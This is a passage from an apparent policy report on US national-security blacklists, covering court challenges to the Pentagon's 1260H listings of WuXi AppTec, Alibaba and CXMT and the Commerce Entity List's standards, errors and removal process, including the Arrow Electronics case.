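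The government's better argument was that WuXi's documented losses, millions of dollars a year, were small against its annual revenue of $6.7 billion. Boasberg replied that the law does not require losses to reach a particular percentage of revenue, and that WuXi's had kept growing after it filed its motion. He also rejected the suggestion that delisting would bring the work back. Some customers had said they were only waiting for the company's name to come off the list, but others had already gone to competitors.

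WuXi's later results make the damage look modest. Its shares fell 3.7 percent in Hong Kong and 2.6 percent in Shanghai on the first trading day after the listing. Yicai's *WuXi AppTec Rises After Judge Blocks US From Labeling Biotech Firm* (2026) reports that by August 10 the Shanghai shares had risen nearly 83 percent from their low on that first trading day. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) links to an October report that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was up 38.6 percent. These figures suggest that a large company with a good lawsuit can survive a false or unproven label, though a smaller one might not last until the ruling. They do not prove that the label was harmless, because the injunction limited its effect from August and drug contracts often run for years.

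Of these reactions, the supplier's is the most relevant to chip controls. Section 1260H does not prohibit exports, yet a company stopped shipping to WuXi because of the list. A chip seller could easily do the same to a listed AI developer, and a report that nobody outside the Pentagon had checked would then have the effect of an export control.

### The injunction and the November removal

On August 7, 2026, Boasberg barred the Pentagon from enforcing the designation or giving it any effect while the lawsuit continues. He had to find all three grounds likely unlawful, because the government argued that any one of them would support the listing. He recognized the government's security interest but thought the public also had an interest in an accurate list, because Congress had defined who belongs on it and required a justification for each name. He refused to suspend the injunction during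 an appeal and set WuXi's bond at one dollar.

The judge did not decide that WuXi falls outside the definition. The Pentagon never considered whether a holding of the size described in the web posts could count as ownership, so he left that question open, noting only that Friedman had required some control in DJI's case. He also did not need to rule on WuXi's claims that the Pentagon denied it due process and that the definition of "affiliated with" is unconstitutionally vague. The Pentagon could list the company again if it described its evidence accurately and explained why that evidence met the test.

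WuXi stayed on the list for another three months. On November 9, a notice announced that the Deputy Secretary had decided to remove it to comply with the court's order. The notice left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again if it had further grounds, according to Zhang (2026) in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. Chinese commentators in the article treat the removal as proof that WuXi has no military involvement, but the notice contained no such concession, and in granting the injunction the court had found only that the Pentagon's stated reasons probably failed.

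The removal also does not settle WuXi's position under the BIOSECURE Act. The budget office must publish its first list of biotechnology companies of concern by December 18, 2026, and only one of the law's two routes onto that list requires a 1260H listing. Greenberg Traurig points out that the office could still name WuXi by the other route if it finds that the company acts for or under the control of a foreign adversary's government, has some involvement in biotechnology and poses a national security risk. Under that route, a company gets notice and a review before the decision becomes final, which WuXi did not get from the Pentagon.

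## Alibaba, CXMT and the June 2026 list of Chinese military companies

In the notice of June 8, 2026 that named WuXi AppTec, the Pentagon also listed Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers. The Section 1260H list now had 188 entities, up from 134 in 2025 according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), counted 17 new parent companies, 48 new subsidiaries of companies already on the list, and ten removals. (Those figures come to 189, so one of the published counts is slightly off.)

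The newly listed parent companies include the robot maker Unitree, the lidar maker RoboSense and the optical component maker Innolight. One of the newly listed subsidiaries is Tianyi Cloud, part of China Telecom. The Pentagon kept Tencent and Huawei on the list, along with the AI companies SenseTime, CloudWalk and Yitu, the server makers Inspur and Sugon, and the chipmaker SMIC. It also kept the memory-chip makers ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory processors use while they calculate, and YMTC makes flash memory for storage.

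The Pentagon removed the ten companies because it found that they did not operate in the United States. A chip supplier would therefore be wrong to treat removal as evidence that a company does not work for the PLA. COSCO Shipping Finance, for example, came off the list while its parent, the shipping group COSCO, stayed on it as a company that "officially acts on behalf of the PLA".

The Pentagon's published findings are much narrower than Fortune's (2026) report that the United States had declared Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to be aiding China's armed forces.

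### Six justifications

For six of the companies that matter most to AI, the justifications in the Federal Register notice come to this:

| Company | Ties to civilian agencies | Ties to military or defense bodies | State award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC; affiliated with MIIT | None stated | None stated |
| Baidu | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC; affiliated with MIIT | None stated | None stated |
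| Tencent | None stated | Indirectly affiliated with the PLA | None stated |
| CXMT | Directly and indirectly affiliated with MIIT; indirectly affiliated with SASAC | None stated | None stated |
| YMTC | Indirectly owned by SASAC; indirectly affiliated with MIIT | Indirectly affiliated with SASTIND | None stated |
| Unitree | Indirectly owned by SASAC and indirectly affiliated with it | None stated | "Little Giant" |

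None of the six justifications names a military customer or a product that the PLA uses. Only Tencent's mentions the PLA, without explaining the connection. The Pentagon may have better evidence in its internal reports, but people outside the government cannot tell from the notice whether these companies do military work.

The Pentagon cited other kinds of evidence elsewhere in the notice. It relied on a "Single Champion" or "Little Giant" award for 19 companies, including Unitree, and on being located in or tied to a military-civil fusion zone for six, including BYD and DJI. It cited a military production license, which is much stronger evidence of military work, only once, for the navigation company Wuhan Geosun.

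The justifications for Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime are identical apart from the company's name. "Affiliated with MIIT" could describe a joint research laboratory or a seat on a standards committee. MIIT also regulates China's internet industry, so every large internet company deals with it. The law requires a "close" association, and Friedman did not think DJI's help with an MIIT drone standard was enough.

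The links to SASAC are even harder to interpret because its holdings range from shipbuilders to phone networks, and an "indirect" tie may run through any of them. In WuXi's case, "indirectly owned by SASAC" meant that a fund run by a state-owned aircraft maker had once held some WuXi shares. For YMTC and Unitree, the same phrase could mean a controlling stake or a link as minor as WuXi's. If the stakes are small, both companies could cite Friedman's ruling that ownership requires some degree of control.

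The Pentagon listed Tencent, CXMT and YMTC based only on each company's relationship with a named state body. It did not find that any of them was a military-civil fusion contributor, although *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (FDD, 2026) describes the whole list as companies that support that program. Relying on these relationships makes the listings easier to defend, because the Pentagon doesn't have to show that memory chips or a messaging service contribute to China's defense industry, and a company cannot win a challenge just by proving that its customers are civilians.

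The Pentagon listed Alibaba, Baidu and Unitree on both the fusion ground and the SASAC ground. It wrote that each company contributes to the defense industrial base "because" it fits one of the statute's categories. This sounds like the argument Friedman rejected in Hesai's case, that any company in a category automatically contributes. The internal reports may include a separate finding on contribution, as the report on DJI did. If they don't, the fusion ground is vulnerable, but the companies would still have to defeat the SASAC ground.

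If other judges share Boasberg's doubt about whether the law covers "indirect affiliation," the Pentagon would lose its only ground for listing Tencent. It would also lose the SASAC ground for listing Alibaba and Baidu, but would keep the MIIT ground. This would help CXMT much less, because the Pentagon also calls it directly affiliated with MIIT. Unitree and YMTC would still have to contest the ownership findings.

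Congress named "Single Champion" in the statute but not "Little Giant", the title Unitree received, so the Pentagon has to show that "Little Giant" brings the kind of state assistance the statute describes. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar inference about DJI's title, but in that case the Pentagon had an article describing the title's benefits and evidence that DJI routinely claimed subsidies. The notice contains no comparable evidence for Unitree.

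### The February version

The version that the Pentagon posted and withdrew on February 13 already included Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. DLA Piper found it almost identical to the June list, except that it notably omitted CXMT and YMTC. Both companies were on the list in effect at the time, and the June list also includes them.

Diplomacy is the best-supported explanation for the delay. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) reports that Deputy Secretary Feinberg told Congress that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD should be listed. About three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce. The Pentagon listed the companies eight months after the memo, a few weeks after the two presidents met in Beijing. WuXi's complaint also cites press reports of a disagreement between the White House and the Pentagon. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard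 to see what else would hold up a nearly finished list for four months.

Diplomacy explains the treatment of the memory makers less well. Dropping them could have been a concession to Beijing, but an odd one, since the same notice would have added Alibaba and BYD. Officials may instead have reviewed the two companies and found the evidence too thin. The Wire China notes that the Pentagon had removed a handful of companies after further investigation over the previous two years. February was also the first time the Pentagon had written a justification for every company, which could have exposed weak cases. If officials did find the evidence too thin, they must have found better evidence by June or changed their minds about the old evidence, and they did not say which.

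A third explanation is that somebody in the government objected to removing CXMT and YMTC, or that leaving them out was a mistake. The June list partly supports this, because restoring the two companies was the only notable change. But putting two names back should take only days, so an objection or a mistake probably does not explain the whole delay. More than one of these explanations may be true.

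In February, the Pentagon issued a notice dropping CXMT from its list of Chinese military companies, then withdrew it the same day. In June, it called CXMT a Chinese military company. CXMT can argue in court that an agency has to explain such a reversal, and the government can answer that the withdrawn notice never decided anything.

### The White House memo about Alibaba

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of providing technical support for Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. This is the most specific accusation against the company, and it does not appear in the Pentagon's notice. According to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*, the memo contained declassified top-secret intelligence, but the Financial Times did not specify the capabilities or operations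 involved. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) adds that the memo gave no details about the targets.

TRT World reports that the memo also claimed Alibaba gives customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, to the Chinese authorities and the PLA. The Financial Times could not verify the claims, and an Alibaba spokesperson called the article's assertions "completely false".

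John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, treated the article as confirmation that Alibaba has no choice but to give Beijing sensitive customer data and information about security flaws. He argued in a committee press release, *Moolenaar* (2025), that this is because Chinese law applies to the company everywhere. That may be right, but it would be equally true of any other Chinese company, so it is not evidence about Alibaba in particular.

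If Alibaba did support military operations, that would be a far better reason to keep advanced chips from it than a tie to the industry ministry. Alibaba rents out computing power, and a cloud company that works for the PLA could run military AI on chips it had bought for its shopping site. The claim about customer data gives Americans a reason not to use Alibaba's services, but it is little evidence of what the company would do with more chips.

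The public evidence for either claim is a newspaper's account of a memo whose sources remain secret. When the Pentagon listed Alibaba seven months later, it did not give any tie to the PLA as a reason. The need to protect intelligence sources does not fully explain this omission, since the Pentagon was willing to write that Tencent was "indirectly affiliated with the PLA" without giving details. Perhaps officials did not think the intelligence would hold up in court, or chose the grounds that were easiest to prove. Under the *Chenery* rule, the government cannot use the memo to defend the listing unless the Pentagon relied on the same claims in making its decision.

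### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba sued on June 23 in the federal court in San Jose, California. It called the listing "the product of political pressure and inaccurate, unsupported assertions", according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), and said it held no military certification or license and had no relationship with SASAC. Stempel and Chiacu (2026) quote its statement that no member of its board "has any military affiliation".

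The denial about SASAC directly addresses one of the Pentagon's grounds. The points about licenses and directors matter less legally, because the Pentagon did not claim that Alibaba had a military license or that military officers sat on its board. They would matter more for finding out whether Alibaba is a military supplier.

*Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, a case summary with the court's docket from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, describes Alibaba's claims that the Pentagon's decision was arbitrary, that the company received no due process and that the law is unconstitutionally vague. Alibaba also challenges the rule barring the Pentagon from giving contracts to companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed company.

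Alibaba asked the court to deal with the lobbying rule first. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the rule in practice made lobbyists choose between Chinese clients and American defense contractors, and that they chose the contractors. Lobbying is one way to contest a designation without going to court, so the rule left listed companies less able to argue against the label.

On July 5 Judge Eumi Lee approved an interim agreement between Alibaba and the government. Under the agreement, the Pentagon would not apply the lobbying rule to Alibaba until she decided the company's request for an injunction or 60 days passed after the hearing, whichever came first. She held the hearing on August 27 and ruled on October 26, the sixtieth day.

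Lee granted the injunction. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, report that the government may not deny a company Pentagon contracts because it, its parent or its subsidiaries do business with a firm that lobbies for Alibaba. Their source said Alibaba had fired dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the June listing. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) says instead that the lobbying firms rushed to cut ties. Two BYD subsidiaries also sued over the lobbying rule in September, arguing that it violated their First Amendment rights.

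The injunction is a victory for Alibaba, but it applies only to the lobbying rule. Alibaba remains on the list and subject to the other restrictions, and its challenge to the designation was pending when Lee ruled.

In that challenge Alibaba has one disadvantage compared with companies that sued in Washington, because California is outside the D.C. Circuit. Lee therefore doesn't have to follow the Hesai decision, which requires the Pentagon to show a company its unclassified evidence before listing it, though she may still find the reasoning persuasive. The docket shows that Alibaba told her about recent decisions on August 13, within a week of the WuXi ruling, and on August 20, two days after the Hesai ruling. The government could reply that Alibaba knew for months that a listing was likely, from the reports about Feinberg's letter and from the February version, but that knowledge is of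 limited use to a company that has not seen the evidence.

The government gave notice on July 30 that it had produced the administrative record. Alibaba's lawyers can therefore begin comparing the Pentagon's statements with its sources, as WuXi's lawyers did.

Investors did not seem to think the listing itself would hurt the companies much. On the afternoon of June 8, Alibaba's American shares were down 1 percent and Baidu's 2.1 percent, according to Fortune. Investors had already seen the February version, though, so some of the effect may have come earlier. WilmerHale thinks the more serious danger for companies with American investors is being added later to the Treasury list, which would bar Americans from trading their shares.

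### CXMT's lawsuit

CXMT sued the Pentagon in federal court in Washington on August 28, ten days after the Hesai ruling. It had been on the list since January 2025. Global Times' *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion article in Chinese state media, reports that the company called its listing arbitrary, unsupported by evidence and a violation of its right to due process. The Pentagon declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026).

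CXMT says that it makes DRAM chips "for civilian and commercial use, not for military use", as quoted in The News International's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese Military Company' blacklist designation* (2026). This argument probably won't win the case even if it is true, because the Pentagon listed CXMT for its ties to MIIT and SASAC, and under the 2024 amendments those ties need not involve anything military. CXMT will have to show that the Pentagon got the facts wrong, or that the relationships are not "close".

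In *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), an article from the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, Shanghai compliance lawyer Mark Shi similarly says that the case would test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-asset regulator are enough for a military label. That makes it a clearer test of the amended law than DJI's case, in which the older definition applied, or WuXi's, in which the Pentagon had misread its sources.

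The due-process claim looks stronger. The Hesai decision binds the Washington court, so CXMT has a good chance of winning this claim if the Pentagon did not show it the unclassified evidence before the June listing. A win might not help CXMT much immediately, since the D.C. Circuit left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon repeated the process. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a ruling in CXMT's case.

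The direct legal effect on CXMT's sales may be limited. WilmerHale says the 2027 ban on listed companies' products does not cover finished goods that contain their components, so the ban by itself would not stop the Pentagon from buying a laptop with a CXMT memory chip inside. The listing also does not prohibit an American company from selling CXMT the tools it needs to make more advanced chips, although a cautious supplier may decide not to.

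### Asking the Pentagon to reconsider

A company can ask the Pentagon to reconsider its listing without suing, using a procedure set out at the end of the June notice. The company emails its contact details and those of a representative, says that it wants reconsideration, and explains in detail, "with supporting evidence", why it should come off the list. It may argue that the Pentagon never had a sufficient basis for the listing or that circumstances have since changed.

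The notice sets no deadline for an answer and no standard of proof for the company to meet, and it does not guarantee a hearing or access to the evidence. A company therefore has to rebut a claim such as "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" without knowing which relationship the Pentagon means. When WuXi tried this in its letter of June 8, it could not have known that the Pentagon's ownership claim depended on a misread percentage on a web page.

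The few known results are discouraging for companies seeking removal. The Pentagon refused DJI's 2023 petition and relisted Hesai in 2024 after receiving the company's rebuttal. Tencent has been seeking removal since 2025, according to Fortune, and was listed again in June. WuXi came off the list in November only because of a court order. The removals that The Wire China mentions show that the Pentagon does sometimes reverse its decisions, though some of those companies may never have asked it to. The ten removals in June were all based on the companies' American operations, so they don't show that any company has persuaded the Pentagon that it has no military ties.

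A request can still be worthwhile because the Pentagon has to issue the list every year. Documents a company submits now should become part of the administrative record for the next decision, as Hesai's letters did in October 2024. A judge can then ask whether the Pentagon considered them.

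## The Entity List and the Arrow Electronics removals

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts sales to the companies on it, so it controls compute much more directly than the Pentagon's June 2026 list, which did not by itself stop anyone from selling chips to Alibaba or CXMT. Yet the government needs less evidence to put a company on the Entity List, and the company has far less chance of overturning the decision in court.

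### A test of risk

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) broadened the grounds for listing foreign parties and introduced the test still in use. The agency reasoned that controls on a whole country or product were too broad for a problem with one buyer, while denying that buyer all exports could be too rigid.

The End-User Review Committee may list a foreign party if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

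"Reasonable cause to believe" is a lower standard than a finding that the claim is true, or even probably true. "Specific" facts concern the party itself, so the committee should not list a distributor in Shenzhen merely because other distributors there resell to Iran. An invoice naming the distributor would be specific. "Articulable" means that an official could put the facts into words, but the regulation does not require the official to share them with the company.

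A company can be listed for past, present or possible future conduct. One that stopped supplying a missile program five years ago can qualify, as can one that has never supplied anything but might. The interests at stake are also broad. BIS gives five examples of conduct that could justify a listing, including support for terrorism and certain arms transfers, but the committee can list companies for other conduct too. The conduct need not involve American goods.

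Under the risk test, officials can be unsure both of the facts and of what those facts will lead to. Neither "reasonable cause" nor "significant risk" is defined numerically, but a hypothetical example shows how the two uncertainties combine. Suppose officials see a 40 percent chance that a distributor sells to a front company, and a 25 percent chance that a distributor that does so will end up supplying a weapons program. The chance that the distributor supplies one by this route is then 10 percent (0.4 × 0.25). The committee could reasonably list it, even though nine out of ten companies in its position would never supply a weapons program this way.

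Such a company's listing would not be false, because the company met the legal test. Even perfect knowledge of what every listed company later did would therefore not show how many listings were false.

The Pentagon's test is whether a company is currently a Chinese military company. A company can answer such a finding by showing that a relationship does not exist or has ended, but it is much harder for a company to show that it poses no significant risk.

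Still, the Entity List's test is closer to the one chip controls need. A supplier wants to know whether a shipment might reach a weapons program, and knowing that a company is "affiliated with MIIT" hardly helps it judge that.

### A majority to add, unanimity to remove

Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's procedural rules, any member agency can propose a listing, and the committee votes within 30 days unless every member agrees to wait. It adds a company by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote. The same procedure covers the MEU List.

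When four agencies vote, three can list a company over the objection of the fourth. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so one agency can keep a company on the list even if new evidence persuades the other three that the listing was a mistake. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to a more senior interagency committee, then to a review board and finally to the President. The committee and the board don't have to be unanimous. The company has no right to start such an appeal.

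These voting rules make a wrongful listing more likely to last than a failure to list a company. This imbalance is defensible for advanced chips, since officials can restore a company's access later but cannot easily recover chips already shipped. It is harder to defend when the government takes years to reconsider a listing.

BIS doesn't have to warn a company before listing it. Congress exempted these decisions from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, so BIS issues a final rule that can take effect immediately. Goods already in transit usually get a short grace period, about a month for the companies listed in October 2025.

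The published reasons for listing a company range from fairly detailed to almost empty. In *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused two Chinese firms of acquiring chipmaking equipment for two named subsidiaries of SMIC without a license, which is specific enough for a company to answer. BIS listed four other firms, all named NetForward, saying only that they might evade export controls and divert goods to listed companies. Those firms could learn from this that they were considered a risk, but not why.

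BIS can also restrict sales to a company without naming it publicly, by privately telling an exporter that it needs a license to sell specified items to that customer. The same "reasonable cause" standard applies. The customer might not learn of the restriction until an order fails to arrive.

A vote to list a company does not always lead to a listing. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved more than 100 Chinese additions, including CXMT, but the Trump administration held them back to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel's procedural rules set no deadline for publishing a decision. An exporter who finds no entry for a Chinese customer therefore cannot assume that officials have reviewed and cleared that customer.

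### When an inspection fails

One of the five examples of conduct that can get a company listed is preventing an end-use check, the inspection BIS uses to confirm where exported goods went. BIS's 2007 proposal covered "deliberately failing or refusing to comply" with a check. The final rule dropped the word "deliberately" and added evasive or delaying conduct. The rule requires a connection between the company's behavior and the failed check, but not an outright refusal.

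In September 2025, BIS added the Indian firm AR Sales and the Turkish firm Dentun Elektronik to the Entity List, partly because they had evaded inspections. BIS also accused both of sending American goods to Russia, so the evasion added to other evidence. Evasion is a reasonable ground for suspicion by itself, because an honest buyer can usually show an inspector the goods.

That reasoning does not extend to checks that the buyer's government blocked, which can also lead to a listing. If Beijing cancels an inspection of a server maker, BIS learns only that it cannot check the company, not whether the company is more likely than its competitors to supply the PLA. Requiring a license may still be prudent, but such an entry is not evidence of wrongdoing.

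### Drone parts and Arrow Electronics

Arrow Electronics is a Colorado electronic components distributor with 2024 sales of $28 billion, according to Freifeld of Reuters. On October 8, 2025, BIS added Arrow China Electronics Trading Co. and Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co. to the Entity List. Suppliers then needed a license to send them anything subject to US export jurisdiction, and BIS would presumptively deny applications. Iran International's *US sanctions firms in China, Turkey and UAE over Iran links* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, notes that units of a US-listed company rarely appear on the list.

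The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a single explanation for adding ten companies, including both Arrow entries, in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). Since 2017, countries in the Gulf and Middle East had recovered armed drones operated by Iranian proxies, including the Houthis in Yemen. The debris contained American electronic components, and BIS had information that the ten companies "facilitated the purchase" of some of these components.

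There is little reason to doubt that the drones contained American parts. But outsiders cannot assess the link to each company, because BIS did not identify any component, sale, date or customer, or distinguish one company's role from another's. "Facilitated" could describe a knowing sale to an Iranian agent or an ordinary sale to a customer who resold the part, which is a constant risk for a distributor of Arrow's size. The legal test does not require knowledge, so either sale would count.

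Arrow said its units had complied fully with US regulations. It paused shipments of Texas Instruments products to the units, according to *U.S. sanctions Chinese firms as China tightens rare-earth controls*, an article by the electronics-supply company Sourceability. On October 17, nine days after the listing, the Commerce Department sent Arrow a letter lifting the restrictions pending publication of a formal removal.

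The listing had apparently mixed up two businesses. BIS had given the Hong Kong company six aliases, including "Arrow Asia Pac Ltd" and "Arrow Electronics", the name of the American parent. Arrow's spokesman, John Hourigan, said the six aliases belonged to Arrow but the Hong Kong company did not. He called it an apparent "copycat using a similar name" and said Arrow had found no business relationship with it in its partner and customer records. Freifeld notes that Hourigan had described the same company as a subsidiary when BIS listed it, so Arrow also seems to have been confused at first.

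BIS could have discovered at least part of the problem beforehand. Arrow Asia Pac appeared on a leaked draft of the MEU List in 2020, and the Taipei Times (2020) identified it at the time as a subsidiary of the American distributor. The procedure does not give companies advance notice, but because of the leak, Arrow was able to deny that it was a military end user and prepare to contest the listing before the government had published anything.

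### What the removal did and did not establish

The formal removal took effect on November 10, 2025, about a month after the listing. BIS deleted Arrow China's entry and removed the six aliases from the Hong Kong entry. *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), by Arnold & Porter, the law firm that represented Arrow, describes the aliases as ones that BIS "had associated with a different entity".

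In its removal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said it removed the Arrow parties because it had received information about how the aliases were related to Arrow China, and because all of the parties had promised to strengthen their export compliance. The committee concluded that the parties did not pose a significant risk.

At least two accounts are possible. The copycat may have bought the drone components and BIS may have blamed Arrow China because of the shared name, which would make the listing false. Or Arrow China may have sold some of the components, and the committee may have accepted its promises as enough protection for the future. The compliance commitments fit the second account somewhat better, since a company that was purely a victim of mistaken identity would have little to promise. But Arrow had good reason to promise whatever would end the restrictions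 quickly, even if the listing was a mistake.

BIS didn't withdraw its claim about the drone parts. Its finding of no significant risk concerns the future and doesn't address whether Arrow China "has been involved" in anything. The case is therefore good evidence that BIS put the wrong names in an entry, but it doesn't settle whether BIS's suspicion of Arrow China was unfounded.

### The Hong Kong entry

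Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co. was still on the Entity List on June 10, 2026, with a presumption of denial for license applications, according to Base's *Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co., Ltd*, a page from a screening database. BIS had removed the company's aliases but kept all seven of its addresses.

At least two of those addresses match ones that genuine Arrow companies have used. The entry includes the second and third floors of Green 18, a building in Hong Kong Science Park. *Arrow Electronics Taiwan*, a page from the trade-data service Panjiva, gives the second floor as the address of a genuine Arrow unit. The science park's own directory also has a page on one of the six former aliases (HKSTP, *Arrow Asia Pac Limited*). The entry also includes units on the eleventh floor of the ATL Logistics Centre. A Panjiva shipping record from May 2024 shows Arrow's Singapore company sending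 goods to Texas from what appear to be the same units.

A copycat might have given Arrow's addresses to look genuine. More probably, BIS collected the addresses along with the aliases and left them on the list when it removed the aliases. Either way, an exporter who screens customers by address could still get a match for a genuine Arrow office. The match would not create a license requirement by itself, because BIS listed the company, not the building, but the exporter would have to work out which Arrow it was dealing with.

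The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes lists an address without naming a company. Its rules allow this when several listed companies share the address or when BIS does not know who operates there. The October 2025 notice included three such addresses in Hong Kong, which BIS linked to a procurement network for an Iranian military electronics company. The license requirement applies to every business at those addresses, including any that have no part in the network.

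### Typographical errors

The entry for the logistics center also seems to contain a typo. BIS wrote one range of units as "11001-110012W", while the shipping record has 11001W to 11012W. Such mistakes are common enough that BIS corrects them in batches.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected typographical errors in 27 Entity List entries: 11 in China, nine in Russia, three in Belarus, two in Turkey, and one each in Iran and Pakistan. The errors were in aliases, addresses, license requirements, citations or punctuation. A single rule in August 2024 had added 12 of the 27 parties to the list. Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese university, had been listed since 2001 and the three parties in Belarus since 2010, though later revisions may have introduced the errors in their entries.

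A missing comma does no harm, but a wrong alias can stop shipments to an unrelated company or let shipments to the intended target through, because screening software compares names and addresses. A wrong license requirement changes what the law appears to require. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the 27 affected entries without explaining which kind of error each contained, so the count is a poor measure of the damage. An earlier BIS rule also corrected the addresses of two listed parties.

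The procedural rules require the committee to review the lists regularly and check that names and addresses are accurate. In 2008, BIS planned to hold these reviews every year. The corrections show that someone does check the entries, but it is hard to tell how often.

### How long removal takes

A listed company asks for removal by writing to the committee's chair in English and giving its reasons. The chair passes the request to every member agency, and BIS sends the company a written decision. That decision is final within the Commerce Department, and the company cannot use the department's ordinary appeals process.

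The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says on its website that an appeal takes 30 days from when the committee receives it. But BIS first reviews the appeal itself, with no stated time limit, and the restrictions continue throughout. BIS says they end only once the committee has approved the request and the Federal Register has published the removal. Arrow was treated much better than this procedure describes, because it got a letter that let it resume shipping 24 days before its removal took effect.

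*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025), a law review article, collects several slower cases, including that of Hefei Bitland, a Chinese technology company that BIS listed in July 2020 and removed in October 2024.

| Company | Listed | Removed | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow China | October 2025 | November 2025 | About 1 month |
| Atempo (Turkey) | September 2025 | August 2026 | 11 months |
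| Vortex Electronics, FIMCO and Hosoda Taiwan | 2014–2015 | 2017–2018 | About 3 years |
| Hefei Bitland | July 2020 | October 2024 | Over 4 years |

BIS had accused Atempo of working with another firm to hide shipments of electronics to Russia. Learn Laws' *U.S. Commerce Department Removes Turkish Entity From Export Control Entity List* (2026) attributes the removal to a review by the committee.

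These times are counted from the listing date, and some companies may have waited before asking for removal. They also cover only successful requests, because the Federal Register does not report requests that the committee refused or never decided. The typical wait for an answer could therefore be longer or shorter than the table suggests.

BIS does not appear to publish how many removal requests it receives or grants. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* reports the nearest figure, a BIS estimate made for paperwork purposes, which expected 20 requesters to spend about 15 hours each on the form and supporting material. The estimate also covers the Unverified List. If it is roughly right, very few listed companies ask to be removed, perhaps because they are guilty, expect to lose, or can buy what they need elsewhere. Fifteen hours also seems low for a company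 that has to answer an accusation without knowing the evidence.

Licenses used to give listed companies some relief while they waited for removal. In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) defended the Entity List as "not an embargo" because each entry has its own licensing policy. BIS has since become stricter. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for listed companies, mostly SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The rate fell from about 44 a month to fewer than two. Removal is now the only realistic way for most listed companies to regain access, so delays and mistakes in the removal process harm them more than before.

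### Why courts seldom intervene

WuXi AppTec won its injunction because a judge could compare the Pentagon's claims with its sources. A company on the Entity List generally cannot get that comparison, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. The company therefore cannot sue on the ground that its listing is arbitrary or lacks substantial evidence. It can still argue that the listing violates the Constitution, or that BIS acted so far beyond its legal authority that a court must step in (an *ultra vires* claim).

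The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji Esquel runs a cotton-spinning mill in Xinjiang. In July 2020, BIS listed it with ten other Chinese companies, saying it practiced forced labor involving Muslim minorities. The company denied this, petitioned for removal and then sued. Its lawyer on appeal was James Tysse, who later won Hesai's case against the Pentagon in the same court.

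To win a beyond-authority claim, a company has to show three things:

1. Congress ruled out judicial review only by implication, not expressly.
2. The company has no other way to get its claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

The case depended on the third requirement. Changji Esquel argued that Congress had told the Commerce Department to list threats involving weapons, terrorism, military programs and critical infrastructure, and that human rights were not among them. This reading was plausible because the provision requiring the list refers only to the paragraph on those threats. Human rights appear in a different paragraph, which covers the purposes of export controls.

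Judge Gregory Katsas answered that another provision lets the department take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law unless something prohibits it, and that nothing clearly prohibited listing a company over human rights. To win, the challenger had to show more than an ordinary error of interpretation, and the court gave the government additional deference because the case involved foreign affairs. Katsas repeated an earlier description of such claims as a "Hail Mary pass", meaning that they rarely succeed.

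Changji Esquel also argued that BIS had broken its own regulation by listing it without "specific and articulable facts". Katsas doubted that violating a regulation could support a beyond-authority claim. Even if it could, he wrote, this kind of review gives judges "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation". Checking the evidence would restore the review that Congress had removed.

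Officials therefore police their own compliance with the Entity List's evidence standard. If BIS had listed WuXi based on the same misread 5.32 percent figure, a court following *Changji Esquel* would probably have had to let the listing stand, because even a plain factual mistake does not violate a clear statutory prohibition. The Pentagon's mistakes may be better documented than BIS's only because courts can examine the Pentagon's records.

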